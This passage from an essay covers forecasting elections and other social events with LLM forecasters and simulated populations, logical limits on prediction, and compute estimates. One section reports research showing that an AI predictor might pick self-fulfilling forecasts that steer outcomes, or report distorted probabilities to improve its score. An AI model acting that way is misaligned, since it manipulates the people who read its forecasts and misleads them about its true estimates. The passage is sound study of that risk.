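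The researchers chose their approach partly because simulating agents one by one is costly and its calibration is fragile. They also think a group's reaction to an event is easier to predict than the event itself, particularly when the event is a sudden shock such as a natural disaster. Their target is therefore much narrower than the optimists'. The system predicts what traders will believe tomorrow, and those traders may be wrong. It also relies on real people to read the polls, argue and risk their money, so it can't work where no market exists.

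### Forecasting from the news

A language model can also forecast an event without starting from a market price. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this in a loop. The model receives a question, a date and a list of possible answers. It searches an archive of articles published by that date, reads the ones it chooses, and can write small programs to do calculations. It then gives a probability for each answer. It returns to the same question at a later date, when more news is available.

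Once the event is over, the training program calculates the Brier score of every forecast and adjusts the model to favour the behaviour that led to better scores. All 1,028 training events took place after the developer released the original model, so that model couldn't have memorised the results. Training lowered the Brier score on one set of later questions from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771.

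Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's avoidable error into an information gap and a reporting gap. Suppose all the articles in the archive together support a 70% chance for Alder, but the few that the model finds support only 60%. That difference is the information gap. If the model then reports 80%, it has misjudged the evidence it found, and the difference between 60% and 80% is the reporting gap. Training can reduce both gaps without describing any voters.

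This method has a large supply of training material. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) automatically turns daily news articles into forecasting questions. It takes the articles from fixed monthly archives because ordinary search engines can reveal later information. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) point out that the correct answers become available simply as time passes. Their training improved a model's Brier score by 27%, and the model outperformed one with seven times as many parameters.

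The strongest argument for forecasting without simulated people is that the training directly rewards accurate probabilities. Someone who builds a simulated electorate has to make the voters realistic and hope that this produces an accurate result. A direct forecaster can use a poll as evidence without simulating the people who answered it, and can combine it with past elections and expert opinion.

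What-if questions are harder for a direct forecaster. Candidates who are already ahead often skip debates, so a model trained on past campaigns may wrongly predict that skipping debates would help a candidate win. The social world model can take an imaginary news story as input, and it sensibly predicted that a crash in oil prices would make a Japanese interest-rate rise less likely. But its creators warn that such answers may not isolate cause and effect, and that unusual events take the model beyond what it learned in training.

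### Concessions to the optimists

Neither alternative rules out forecasting human events by simulation, as the optimists hope to do. Epstein says that prediction "might well be feasible", particularly for statistical patterns such as the distribution of epidemic sizes. He adds that before Newton, people would have said about the orbits of the planets what sceptics now say about society. Liang gives predicting the future as the first use for a simulator, and he shares Park's ambition to simulate eight billion people. Farmer expects agent-based models to win acceptance only if they predict better than their rivals, so he doesn't treat what-if questions as a way to avoid that test.

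Direct forecasters can use simulation too. AlphaBet's model can include small simulations in the programs it writes. The social world model's worst published what-if answer also suggests where simulated people might help. Given the premise that a weak yen had brought Japanese companies record profits, the model predicted that an interest-rate rise had become less likely. Its creators explain that a weak yen makes imports more expensive, which adds to inflation and puts pressure on the central bank to raise rates. A simulation with importers, shoppers and central bankers could work through those steps one at a time, if its agents reacted as real people do.

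## The case that no computing speed would be enough

Some sceptics think detailed forecasts would fail, for reasons of logic rather than engineering, even if the simulated importers, shoppers and central bankers reacted as real people do and the computer running them had unlimited speed. People will discover things that nobody knows today, the computer is part of the world it has to predict, and anyone who reads a forecast can react to it.

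### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper made the argument about discoveries in *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was attacking theories, Marxism among them, that claim to have found the laws by which history unfolds. In a 1957 preface, which the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he wrote that he had at last refuted such theories "for strictly logical reasons". The core of the argument has three steps:

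1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Anyone who could have explained in 1930 exactly how to build an atomic bomb would already have made the discovery rather than predicted it. Popper applied the same reasoning to calculating machines, which can't output their own future results before computing them.

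A forecaster can sometimes predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it is. If batteries have improved by 5% a year for decades, the forecaster can reasonably expect another 5% next year. But a detailed forecast has to include which company finds which material, and predicting that seems to require working out the chemistry.

Optimists reasonably reply that simulated researchers might make the discovery. At a speedup of 1,000, simulated chemists do twelve years of work in less than five days. Suppose they find a new battery material in the twelfth year, and the simulation then shows which carmakers and oil exporters it hurts. The operator now has a forecast that depends on future knowledge, which Popper thought impossible.

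But the operator now has the recipe for the material too, so the simulation has brought the discovery forward more than it has predicted it. If the operator patents the material next week, the real world gets the battery twelve years early and the forecast is wrong. The forecast can come true only if the operator keeps the recipe secret and nobody else finds it early, including others running their own fast simulations.

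The reply also works better for mathematics, which needs little outside data, than for chemistry. When a simulated chemist mixes two compounds, the software determines the result, which is reliable only if the programmers already got the relevant chemistry right. A simulation that leaves out unknown facts about nature can't produce surprises that depend on them.

Popper's conclusion is broader than his premises justify. New knowledge strongly influences history, but it affects some parts more than others. Party loyalties, money and the candidates' records will probably decide most of what happens between Alder and Birch in the next 21 days, and none of these depends on a scientific breakthrough. Popper himself accepted that certain developments could be predicted under certain conditions. Mises Wire, the online magazine of a free-market institute, mentions a related objection, that Marx described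 tendencies and didn't make unconditional predictions. That might defend Marx against Popper, but knowing tendencies isn't enough to give a detailed account of the year 2060.

### A computer inside the world it predicts

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the state of everything in the universe at one moment and could calculate the entire future from it. Wolpert proved in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* that no computer inside the universe can be guaranteed to do this, even if the universe is deterministic.

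The proof is a version of the liar's paradox. Suppose a computer must answer a question by showing "yes" or "no" on its screen at noon, and the question is whether the screen will show "no". If it shows "no", the correct answer was "yes", and if it shows "yes", the correct answer was "no", so the computer is wrong either way.

That looks like a trick question about the computer, but Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, turns it into a question about the future of the world:

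1. List every state the world could be in at noon with "yes" on the screen.
2. Use the laws of physics to work out what each of those states will have become by one o'clock.
3. Ask the computer whether the world at one o'clock will be in a state that is not on this second list.

If the screen shows "yes", the world will be in one of the listed states, so the answer should have been "no". If the screen shows "no", the world will be in some other state, so the answer should have been "yes". A better program would not fix this. Even if the operator typed the correct answer into the computer's memory beforehand, the screen would still be wrong.

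The proof holds even for an infinitely fast computer, and for a "computer" that includes its human operators. In that sense the sceptics are literally right that no speed would be enough. The proof doesn't depend on small causes having large effects, or on some problems having no computational shortcut.

A second computer could answer the question that defeats the first, but Wolpert also proved that two computers can't both be able to predict each other if they can be set up independently. Suppose Alder's campaign and Birch's campaign each own a simulator with a yes-or-no output. If each simulator can always predict the other, Alder's has a setting that makes its output match Birch's, and Birch's has a setting that makes its output the opposite of Alder's, which it would use to answer the question "Will Alder's simulator output no?" If both campaigns chose those settings at the same time,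 the two outputs would have to be both the same and different. That's impossible, so at least one simulator can't always predict the other. Adding a third machine to choose between predictors doesn't help. Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) treats the collection as one larger predictor, to which the original result applies.

The theorem does only limited damage to forecasting. It rules out a guarantee of being right about everything, and the proof does this with a question constructed from the computer's own answer. The outcome of "Will Alder win?" doesn't depend on the computer's answer unless voters learn of it. Wolpert points out that the limits are often irrelevant in practice, because people usually care about particular questions. For any single question, some device exists that answers it correctly, although the proof doesn't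 show how to build one. The same mathematics rules out an infallible all-purpose camera and an infallible memory, but fallible ones are still useful.

Wolpert's theorems leave plenty of room for good but imperfect forecasts. In one case, two machines try to predict each other, and each has two settings, chosen independently with equal odds. He measures accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The product of the two accuracies can't exceed 1/4, so both machines can score 1/2. He leaves probability forecasts, such as 70% for Alder, for later work, but the theorems don't rule out well-founded ones.

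### When a published forecast can still come true

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would change what they did in response to an authoritative forecast. If the forecaster allowed for their reaction and published a corrected forecast, people would react to that too, and so on forever.

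Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered whether a forecast of prices could be correct after everyone had read it and reacted. The social scientist Herbert Simon considered the same question for elections in a paper that year. They concluded that such a forecast could exist.

Suppose Alder's share of the vote depends on the published forecast *p* in this way:

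Alder's share = 0.40 + 0.3*p*

If the newspapers publish 50%, Alder gets 55%. If they publish 65%, Alder gets 59.5%. To find a forecast that comes true, set the share equal to *p*:

*p* = 0.40 + 0.3*p*

0.7*p* = 0.40

*p* = 0.571

If the newspapers publish 57.1%, voters react to it and Alder gets 57.1%.

If the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, at least one forecast matches the result it produces. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains why with a drawing. The forecast is on the horizontal axis of a square and the result is on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100%. The response is a line from the left edge to the right edge, and correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. A forecast of 0% can't be too high, so the line starts on or above the diagonal. A forecast of 100% can't be too low, so the line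 ends on or below it. Because the line has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

Morgenstern's endless corrections are a separate matter. In the example, they would converge on the correct forecast. A forecaster who started at 50% would see 55%, publish that, see 56.5%, and get closer each time, because each correction removes 70% of the remaining error. But suppose voters rallied so strongly to whoever was behind that Alder's share was 1 − *p*. A forecast of 60% would produce 40%, a forecast of 40% would produce 60%, and the corrections would alternate between the two forever. A forecast of 50% would still be right the first time. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to be about corrections that gradually catch up with the public. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it, because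 the forecaster solves the equation before publishing anything.

To do that, the forecaster has to know the equation. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls this a stringent requirement, since it includes knowing how far the public will believe the forecast. A simulated world could help here. The modeller could publish a forecast of 50% in the simulated newspapers, then 55%, then 60%, run an ensemble of simulations for each, and look for the forecast that matches the simulated result. This is a what-if question, and the answer is only as accurate as the simulated voters' reactions to polls.

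Researchers don't agree on what those reactions are. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found that voters move towards parties that are gaining in the polls, but found no sympathy for parties that are losing. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, reports that published studies differ on how strong either effect is.

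*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes another possibility, in which the favourite's supporters stay at home because a forecast shows their candidate as almost certain to win. Under the paper's formula, if Alder would have a 90% chance of winning with no forecast, publishing "90%" cuts that chance to about 64%. The forecast that would match Alder's chance after publication is about 78%.

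### Where no published forecast is right, or too many are

The theorem fails if people's response to the forecast jumps. Suppose Alder's supporters relax whenever the published forecast is 50% or more, and Alder gets 48%. Whenever it is below 50%, they rush to the polls and Alder gets 52%, so no published figure can be right. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors think the theorem rarely applies to human societies, because they consider smooth responses unrealistic there.

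That seems too pessimistic for a large electorate. Some voters relax when they read 50%, others only at 53% or 58%, and millions of separate jumps at different places add up to something close to a smooth curve. But if Alder reads a forecast of whether they will attend the debate and is determined to do the opposite, no other voters' reactions smooth out the jump. Detailed forecasts are often about what a named person will do, so they are more exposed to this problem than forecasts of averages.

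*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can handle even jumps by choosing between forecasts at random. In the example, the forecaster could publish 49.9% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The forecasts and the results would then both average 50%, but every forecast would be wrong about which side won. Perdomo proves more generally that forecasts can pass demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in what happens. The method also relies on repeated trials. Its error shrinks roughly with the square root of their number, so it suits a hospital making thousands of predictions better than a single election.

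The theorem has other gaps. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

Sometimes the problem is that several different forecasts would each be accurate if published. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who expect a run withdraw their money. With the response curve they chose, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes the true chance match the forecast. All three forecasts are honest, but the bank would probably survive if the AI gave 10% and fail if it gave 90%, so the AI's choice of forecast helps decide what happens. *Conditioning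 Predictive Models* (2023) warns that an AI predictor might favour highly stable worlds because they are the easiest to predict.

Scoring the forecaster can make this worse. Suppose the earlier formula, 0.40 + 0.3*p*, gives Alder's chance of winning instead of Alder's share. The honest forecast is still 57.1%, with an expected Brier score of 0.2449. But publishing 62.5% gives a slightly better score, 0.2438, even though the true chance is then only 58.75%, because that chance is further from 50% and the outcome is therefore less uncertain. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such incentives are typical when forecasts affect outcomes, and errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common in their toy simulations. Training a model on past events, as was done with AlphaBet, doesn't create this incentive, because no forecast can change an event that is already over.

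### Secret forecasts and rival forecasters

The simplest way to stop people from reacting to a forecast is to keep it secret. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, and concluded that the main difficulty in predicting society is getting the private prediction right.

But a forecast that nobody acts on is of little use to the person who paid for it. If Alder's campaign learns in secret that Alder will skip the debate and lose, it will send Alder to the debate, and the forecast will be wrong. A conditional forecast avoids this problem, because "If Alder skips, the chance of winning is 62%" can still be correct when Alder attends. When someone else makes the decision, the forecaster must also predict that person's reaction. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds that the best forecast is unbiased if the forecaster knows exactly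 how the decision-maker will respond, but generally biased if the response is uncertain.

Competition among forecasters reduces each one's power to steer people. *Performative Power* (2022) models firms that make predictions about the same population. As the number of firms grows, the result approaches a self-consistent forecast, because no single firm has much influence. If the firms collude, they regain the power of a monopoly. Oesterheld and colleagues get a similar result for prediction markets made up of small traders. However, the public still reacts to the forecasters' combined output, and each forecaster now has to predict the others. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) examines whether enough competition could tip a market from stable predictions into chaos.

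Rival forecasters undermine each other's predictions most in financial markets. If several funds with good simulators all learn that a share price will rise 10% by next Friday, they buy today, the price rises today, and the gain they expected next week disappears. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) argues that trading removes any pattern that people can exploit, leaving only the returns that compensate investors for risk. The argument assumes that traders can increase their bets without cost, so real markets may keep some small patterns. A self-consistent forecast still exists, but it predicts little more than the absence of easy profits.

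Only Wolpert's argument is purely about certainty, and it doesn't rule out forecasts that give probabilities. Popper's rules out detailed predictions of whatever depends on future discoveries, which is a small part of the next three weeks and a very large part of the next thirty years. Reactions to forecasts rule out some detailed predictions even over a few days, especially of tradable prices and of people who can read the forecast and want to defy it. None of the three arguments rules out a private forecast that gives Alder a 70% chance of winning and describes the most likely ways to lose. To show that such a forecast must fail, the sceptics need evidence about how much of the present a modeller can measure and how quickly the mistakes grow.

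## How much computing a simulated population needs

A campaign can't use a private forecast of Alder's chances if it can't afford the computing. Cannell left the arithmetic for another article, and Spigler did only a few lines of it. The amount of computing needed depends heavily on how fast the simulation must run. One large AI company already has roughly enough chips to run eight billion simple agents in real time, but all the chips in the world couldn't run a thousand brain-like agents through 30 years in 30 seconds.

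### The cost formula

Computing power needed = (agents × FLOP/s per agent + environment) × speedup × runs

FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains that using fewer bits for each number makes it less precise. Much of AI chips' speed comes from using 8-bit numbers, while scientific supercomputers usually use 64-bit numbers, so comparisons between the two are rough.

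The figure per agent is for an agent living at normal speed, so it has to be multiplied by the speedup. It has to be multiplied by the full number of runs only if they all happen at the same time.

The environment is everything that isn't an agent, such as streets, shops, weather and crops. Spigler assumed that simulating it takes almost no computing. *AI Metropolis* (Xie, Kang and colleagues, 2024) supports him with the one detailed record of a language-model town, in which the language model took about 95% of the running time. But that town is a small grid with simple objects such as refrigerators and coffee machines, so the result may not hold for a more detailed environment.

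In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a much richer environment, in which simulated people should never notice anything wrong. Like Cannell, he would simulate whatever is far from the residents in less detail, and he would fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks through a microscope. A forecaster can let the residents notice flaws, but a simulated drought has to ruin the crops that a real one would ruin. That could take more or less computing than Bostrom's version, depending on the question.

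### Estimates for one brain

Nobody knows how much computing it takes to imitate a person, and the published estimates count different things.

One estimate Bostrom cites, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, starts from the retina because researchers understand the function of part of it, which is to sharpen contrast. Moravec worked out how many operations per second a computer needs to do the same job, scaled that up to the whole brain, and got about 10^14. This is an estimate of the computing needed to reproduce what the tissue does, without simulating how it does it.

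Bostrom's own earlier estimate multiplies the number of synapses (the connections between nerve cells) by how often they fire. For example, 10^14 synapses that each pass on 100 signals a second make 10^16 operations a second. His range is 10^16 to 10^17, and he adds that simulating the inner workings of each synapse could take more. He also thinks the true requirement may be lower, because the brain probably repeats a lot of its work to make up for unreliable parts, and a reliable computer wouldn't have to.

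The estimates Spigler collected run from 10^13 to 10^25. Most of the highest are for whole brain emulation, which copies a brain in fine physical detail. He doubts this is an efficient way to build an intelligent agent, so he treats those figures as an upper limit and uses 10^16.

These estimates span twelve orders of magnitude, which is too wide a range to be much use. They are also all for the computing needed to do what a brain does, including keeping the body balanced. Predicting how a person will vote might take much less.

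If each agent needs 10^16 FLOP/s, running 100 agents at normal speed takes 10^18 FLOP/s. Spigler gives a range of 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP/s for tens to hundreds of agents running faster than real time. The top of that range would be enough to run 100 agents at 1,000 times normal speed.

### Estimates for a language-model agent

A language-model agent needs far less computing, because the model runs only when the software calls it. Xie and colleagues, who were studying how to schedule such simulations, repeatedly ran the original program for Smallville, the town of 25 agents, and logged every call to the language model. A simulated day averaged 56,700 calls. The average call sent the model 642.6 tokens of text and returned 21.9, for a total of about 665.

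They then replayed the log on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a model does one multiplication and one addition per token for each parameter it uses. That gives 1.6×10^10 operations per token here, leaving aside a further cost that depends on the length of the text. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI computing.) The rest is division:

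Tokens per day, whole town: 56,700 × 665 ≈ 3.8×10^7

Tokens per day, one agent: 3.8×10^7 ÷ 25 ≈ 1.5×10^6

Tokens per second, one agent: 1.5×10^6 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 17.4

FLOP/s, one agent: 17.4 × 1.6×10^10 ≈ 2.8×10^11

This is about 36,000 times less than Spigler's figure for a brain. It's an average over a whole day, including the hours when all 25 agents are asleep. Making the agents cleverer by choosing a model that uses ten times as many parameters per token would need ten times as much computing.

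### Thirty years in thirty seconds

Suppose someone wants to see the next 30 years and is willing to wait 30 seconds. Thirty years is about 9.5×10^8 seconds, so the speedup is 3.2×10^7. For one run, with a free environment:

1,000 brain-like agents: 10^3 × 10^16 × 3.2×10^7 ≈ 3×10^26 FLOP/s

8 billion language-model agents: 8×10^9 × 2.8×10^11 × 3.2×10^7 ≈ 7×10^28 FLOP/s

8 billion brain-like agents: 8×10^9 × 10^16 × 3.2×10^7 ≈ 2.5×10^33 FLOP/s

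These figures can be compared with the world's total AI computing power, which Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Its *AI Chip Sales* compares each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with the H100's, which is about 2×10^15 per second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, and its figures imply about 12 million by the middle of that year. The total grew 2.6-fold in the twelve months to mid-2026, according to a Russian report on Epoch AI's latest count, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). That makes roughly 31 million H100-equivalents, or 6×10^22 FLOP/s.

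This figure is generous, because some of those chips were not yet installed, most of them are in use for other work, and no chip runs at its peak all day. When Epoch AI fitted its model of AI chips to real tests, the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed. But these corrections hardly matter, because the gaps in the table, which shows each population at both speeds, are much larger.

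| Population | FLOP/s for 30 years in 30 seconds | Multiple of world stock | FLOP/s in real time | Multiple of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 brain-like agents | 3×10^26 | 5,000 | 10^19 | 0.00016 |
| 8 billion language-model agents | 7×10^28 | 1.1 million | 2.2×10^21 | 0.036 |
| 8 billion brain-like agents | 2.5×10^33 | 40 billion | 8×10^25 | 1,300 |

If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be large enough for the first case in about 9 years, the second in about 15 and the third in about 26. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that this spending can keep accelerating unless AI transforms the economy.

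Electricity is an even bigger obstacle. *Hidden AI cost*, a Business Today report on Stanford University's AI Index, puts the world's AI data centres at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and 29.6 gigawatts, of which the chips account for 11.8. New York State's peak demand is about 31 gigawatts, and *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) still makes the New York comparison for mid-2026. The data-centre figures are probably based on the chips' rated power rather than measured use. Epoch AI calculates such totals by multiplying the chips' maximum power by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and the rest of the building.

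That is about 1.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At the same efficiency, the thousand brain-like agents would draw about 270,000 gigawatts for their 30 seconds, compared with an average of 120 gigawatts for all of American industry, by Ostrovsky's figure. The eight billion language-model agents would draw about a third as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight, and the eight billion brain-like agents would draw about 12,000 times as much as the Earth receives.

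### The same populations without the hurry

The figures in the table's real-time columns are much lower. A thousand brain-like agents living at normal speed need the arithmetic throughput of about 5,000 H100s, and a typical AI data centre has around 100,000. Spigler's upper figure of 10^21 FLOP/s is about the capacity of xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis at the end of 2025.

Running eight billion language-model agents like those in Smallville in real time would take 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 1.7 million at 65% efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about enough to run one agent for every person alive if it had used them for nothing else. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, which would be $2 per agent.

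Even in real time, with no speedup, eight billion brain-like agents would need 1,300 times the world's computing capacity.

Simulating 30 years in 30 seconds, rather than in real time, takes a machine 32 million times larger but the same total number of operations. The thousand brain-like agents could draw 8.7 megawatts for 30 years or 270,000 gigawatts for 30 seconds. Either way they would use about 2.3 terawatt-hours, roughly what the world's AI data centres would use in three days at full power. The faster run costs more because it needs an enormous number of chips, which it uses for only half a minute.

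With the world's entire stock of computing hardware, the thousand brain-like agents would get through their 30 years in under two days. The eight billion language-model agents would need about 13 months, at a speedup of 28. The eight billion brain-like agents would need 39,000 years, so the period being forecast would be over long before the simulation finished.

Real forecasts rarely look 30 years ahead. Alder's campaign wanted the last 21 days before an election in 12 hours, a speedup of 42. With a million language-model voters:

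10^6 × 2.8×10^11 × 42 ≈ 1.2×10^19 FLOP/s

That is about 5,900 H100s running at peak speed for a single run, which a rich campaign could conceivably rent for half a day. Running an ensemble of 1,000 simulations at once would take 5.9 million, or nearly a fifth of the world's stock. If the campaign simulated only a thousand influential people and represented the voters as percentages, 5,900 chips would be enough for the whole ensemble. All of these figures also assume that the work can be split evenly among the chips, but the events in a conversation have to happen in order, which limits how much of it can be done in parallel.

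Simulating the environment takes a lot of computing because it includes AI. Bostrom noted that a simulation might have to represent its residents' computers down to individual logic elements, because people can check a computer's results, and that machines might eventually take more computing to simulate than brains. That was a distant prospect when he wrote in 2001, but the world's AI chips now perform about 28 times as many operations per second as eight billion language-model agents would need in real time. Giving the simulated AI systems as much computing as the real ones use would therefore take far more computing than simulating the people.

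### Contacts

The estimates so far assume that each agent needs a fixed amount of computing, but the amount depends on how much the agents interact. The Smallville log has about 800 calls between six and seven in the morning, when the agents are getting up, and about 5,000 between noon and one, when they are busy talking. A simulated population in the last weeks of an election campaign would presumably make calls at closer to the noon rate.

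The total amount of reading is roughly:

reading = agents × contacts per agent × tokens read from each contact

In Smallville the middle term is small, because an agent's next move at any given step depends on an average of 1.85 agents, including itself. The others are too far away to see or hear. If that average stays the same, doubling the population doubles the computing needed.

If every agent reads every other agent, the number of readings grows roughly with the square of the population. A group of 25 has 25 × 24 = 600 readings per round, and a group of 1,000 has 999,000. A population 40 times larger therefore needs about 1,700 times as much computing.

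Suppose a simulation of the whole world has eight billion agents, each agent writes one remark a day of 22 tokens, the average length of a reply in Smallville, and every agent reads all of them. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the reading alone would take 3×10^16 FLOP/s per agent, more than Spigler's figure for an entire brain. If each agent reads remarks from only 150 acquaintances, they add about 0.2% to the tokens it handles in a day.

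Nobody reads what everyone else writes, so a sensible model of society doesn't make every agent read every other. The same problem can still occur on a smaller scale. If a modeller puts a 500-member parliament in one chat room, each remark is read by 499 others, so a single round of remarks requires 249,500 readings. Long conversations have a similar problem. If the software sends the model the whole conversation so far before each new remark, doubling the number of remarks requires about four times as much reading.

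### Memory

An average Smallville call had 642.6 input tokens, which is a page or two of text. Calls could be this short because each prompt included only a few retrieved memories. Prompts for today's working agents are much longer. The median request in SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, a test built on recorded sessions of AI agents, has 142,016 input tokens.

Longer prompts cost more in two ways. There are more tokens to process, and each one is more expensive, because the model compares it with the tokens that came before. This comparison is called attention. Epoch AI gives its cost as:

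extra operations per token = 2 × (*d*ₖ + *d*ᵥ) × tokens so far × heads × layers

Here *d*ₖ and *d*ᵥ are the lengths of the lists of numbers the model compares and combines, and the heads are separate comparisons it makes in parallel in each layer. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and both lists have 128 numbers, so every earlier token adds about 520,000 operations. In Smallville, attention accounts for at most about 2% of the computation. With 30,000 earlier tokens, it takes as much computation as everything else combined.

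If the Smallville agents had prompts of 142,016 tokens, and a model of the same size read them from scratch at every call, each agent would need about 2×10^14 FLOP/s. That is some 700 times as much as before and twice Moravec's estimate for a human brain. Language-model agents therefore need little computing when they work from short notes, but not in general.

Epoch AI's calculation for a much larger model shows the same pattern. It covers Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimated that the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second when each request had 8,000 input tokens, and 500 million when each had 128,000. A memory 16 times as long therefore increases the computing needed for each decision 40 times. At 1,000 output tokens per request, the chips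 could give every person on Earth a simulated decision about every 7 minutes with the shorter memory, or every four and a half hours with the longer one.

A system can avoid much of this by storing the intermediate results for text it has already read in a cache. The agent then processes only new text, but each agent needs its own cache, which has to stay in fast memory close to the processor. FLOP/s is a poor measure of how much computing such agents need. Epoch AI has a separate index for them, which assumes 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones per request. On this index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold in FLOP/s, mostly because of the Blackwell chips. *Совокупная мощность* reports that one of the leading chips delivered only about half of its calculated throughput in a test with a real model, and that Epoch AI expects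 the growth to slow.

For brain-like agents, memory could be a worse problem than arithmetic if each agent needs the 125 terabytes that Cannell estimated. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips does enough 8-bit arithmetic for 36 agents at 10^16 FLOP/s each, but its 13.4 terabytes of fast memory would hold only about a tenth of one agent. Running a thousand such agents in real time would take 28 racks for the arithmetic and about 9,300 for the memory, which is a third of all the GB200 racks sold by the end of 2025. The agents might need less fast memory than this, since most people go for years without using most of what they know, and a computer could keep the rarely used knowledge on slower disks. Memory is hardly a problem for language-model agents, because thousands of them can share one copy of the model and differ only in their notes.

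### What physics allows

None of this comes close to a physical limit. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the highest possible speed of a computer weighing one kilogram. In quantum mechanics, the energy of a system limits how quickly it can change from one distinguishable state to another, and the maximum number of changes per second is:

4*E* ÷ *h*

*E* is the energy and *h* is Planck's constant, 6.6×10^(−34) joule-seconds. One kilogram of matter contains 9×10^16 joules, by Einstein's *E* = *mc*², so the formula gives about 5×10^50 operations per second. Bostrom quotes this figure, along with Lloyd's estimate that the machine could store about 10^31 bits.

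Cannell's laptop is well within Lloyd's limit. Simulating eight billion brain-like agents for a thousand years in ten seconds would require 2.5×10^35 FLOP/s, or 2.5×10^44 with Spigler's highest figure for a brain. By Cannell's estimate, the agents' memories would fill less than a millionth of the 10^31 bits. But a computer at Lloyd's limit would use its entire mass as energy for computing and be hotter than the centre of the Sun. No computer can exceed the limit, but that is no reason to think anyone could build one that approaches it.

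Bostrom relies on more modest designs. In one, by the engineer Eric Drexler, a computer the size of a sugar cube, excluding power and cooling equipment, would perform 10^21 instructions per second. If an instruction does about as much as one FLOP, the thousand brain-like agents in the 30-second case need about 320,000 cubes, which would fit in a large refrigerator. The eight billion brain-like agents need 2.5 trillion cubes, about the volume of the Great Pyramid. Another design, a computer with the mass of a large planet, would perform 10^42 operations per second and could simulate those eight billion agents for 30 years in less than a ten-millionth of a second. Nobody has built either computer or anything like it.

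Bostrom's paper estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10^32 to 10^35 operations, which looks too low. At his own rate of 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain, simulating just 30 years of today's population would take 8×10^32 to 8×10^35. As he says, an error of this size makes no difference to his argument, because the planet-sized computer has far more capacity than the simulation needs.

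Heat sets another limit. Under Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information at room temperature must give off at least 3×10^(−21) joules. If every operation erased a single bit, the eight billion brain-like agents at full speedup would give off at least 7,000 gigawatts of heat. Real operations erase many more bits, perhaps hundreds each. In theory, a computer that never erased anything could avoid this limit. Today's data centres use about 9×10^(−13) joules per operation, some 300 million times the minimum for one bit.

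## How far simulated time can run ahead of real time

Extra machines can run all 1,000 simulated elections in an ensemble at the same time, because no run depends on another. They speed up a single conversation much less, because each speaker has to hear a remark before answering it. This waiting limits how far any one run can get ahead of real time. The limit depends on how quickly a machine can finish one decision and how finely the simulation divides time.

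### The critical path

Suppose Alder asks a campaign manager and a pollster whether to skip the debate. The language model needs 2 seconds to write Alder's question, 3 for the manager's reply, 5 for the pollster's reply and 2 for Alder's decision. One machine takes 12 seconds. Two machines can write the advisers' replies at the same time, which reduces the total to:

2 (question) + 5 (pollster's reply) + 2 (decision) = 9 seconds

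A thousand machines would also take 9 seconds, because that is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of calculations in which each has to wait for the one before. The manager's reply isn't on the path, so writing it instantly would save no time. If the pollster wants to hear the manager first, the path grows to 12 seconds and the second machine no longer helps.

Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Shachi*, which describes software for building simulations with language-model agents, give a formula for the running time:

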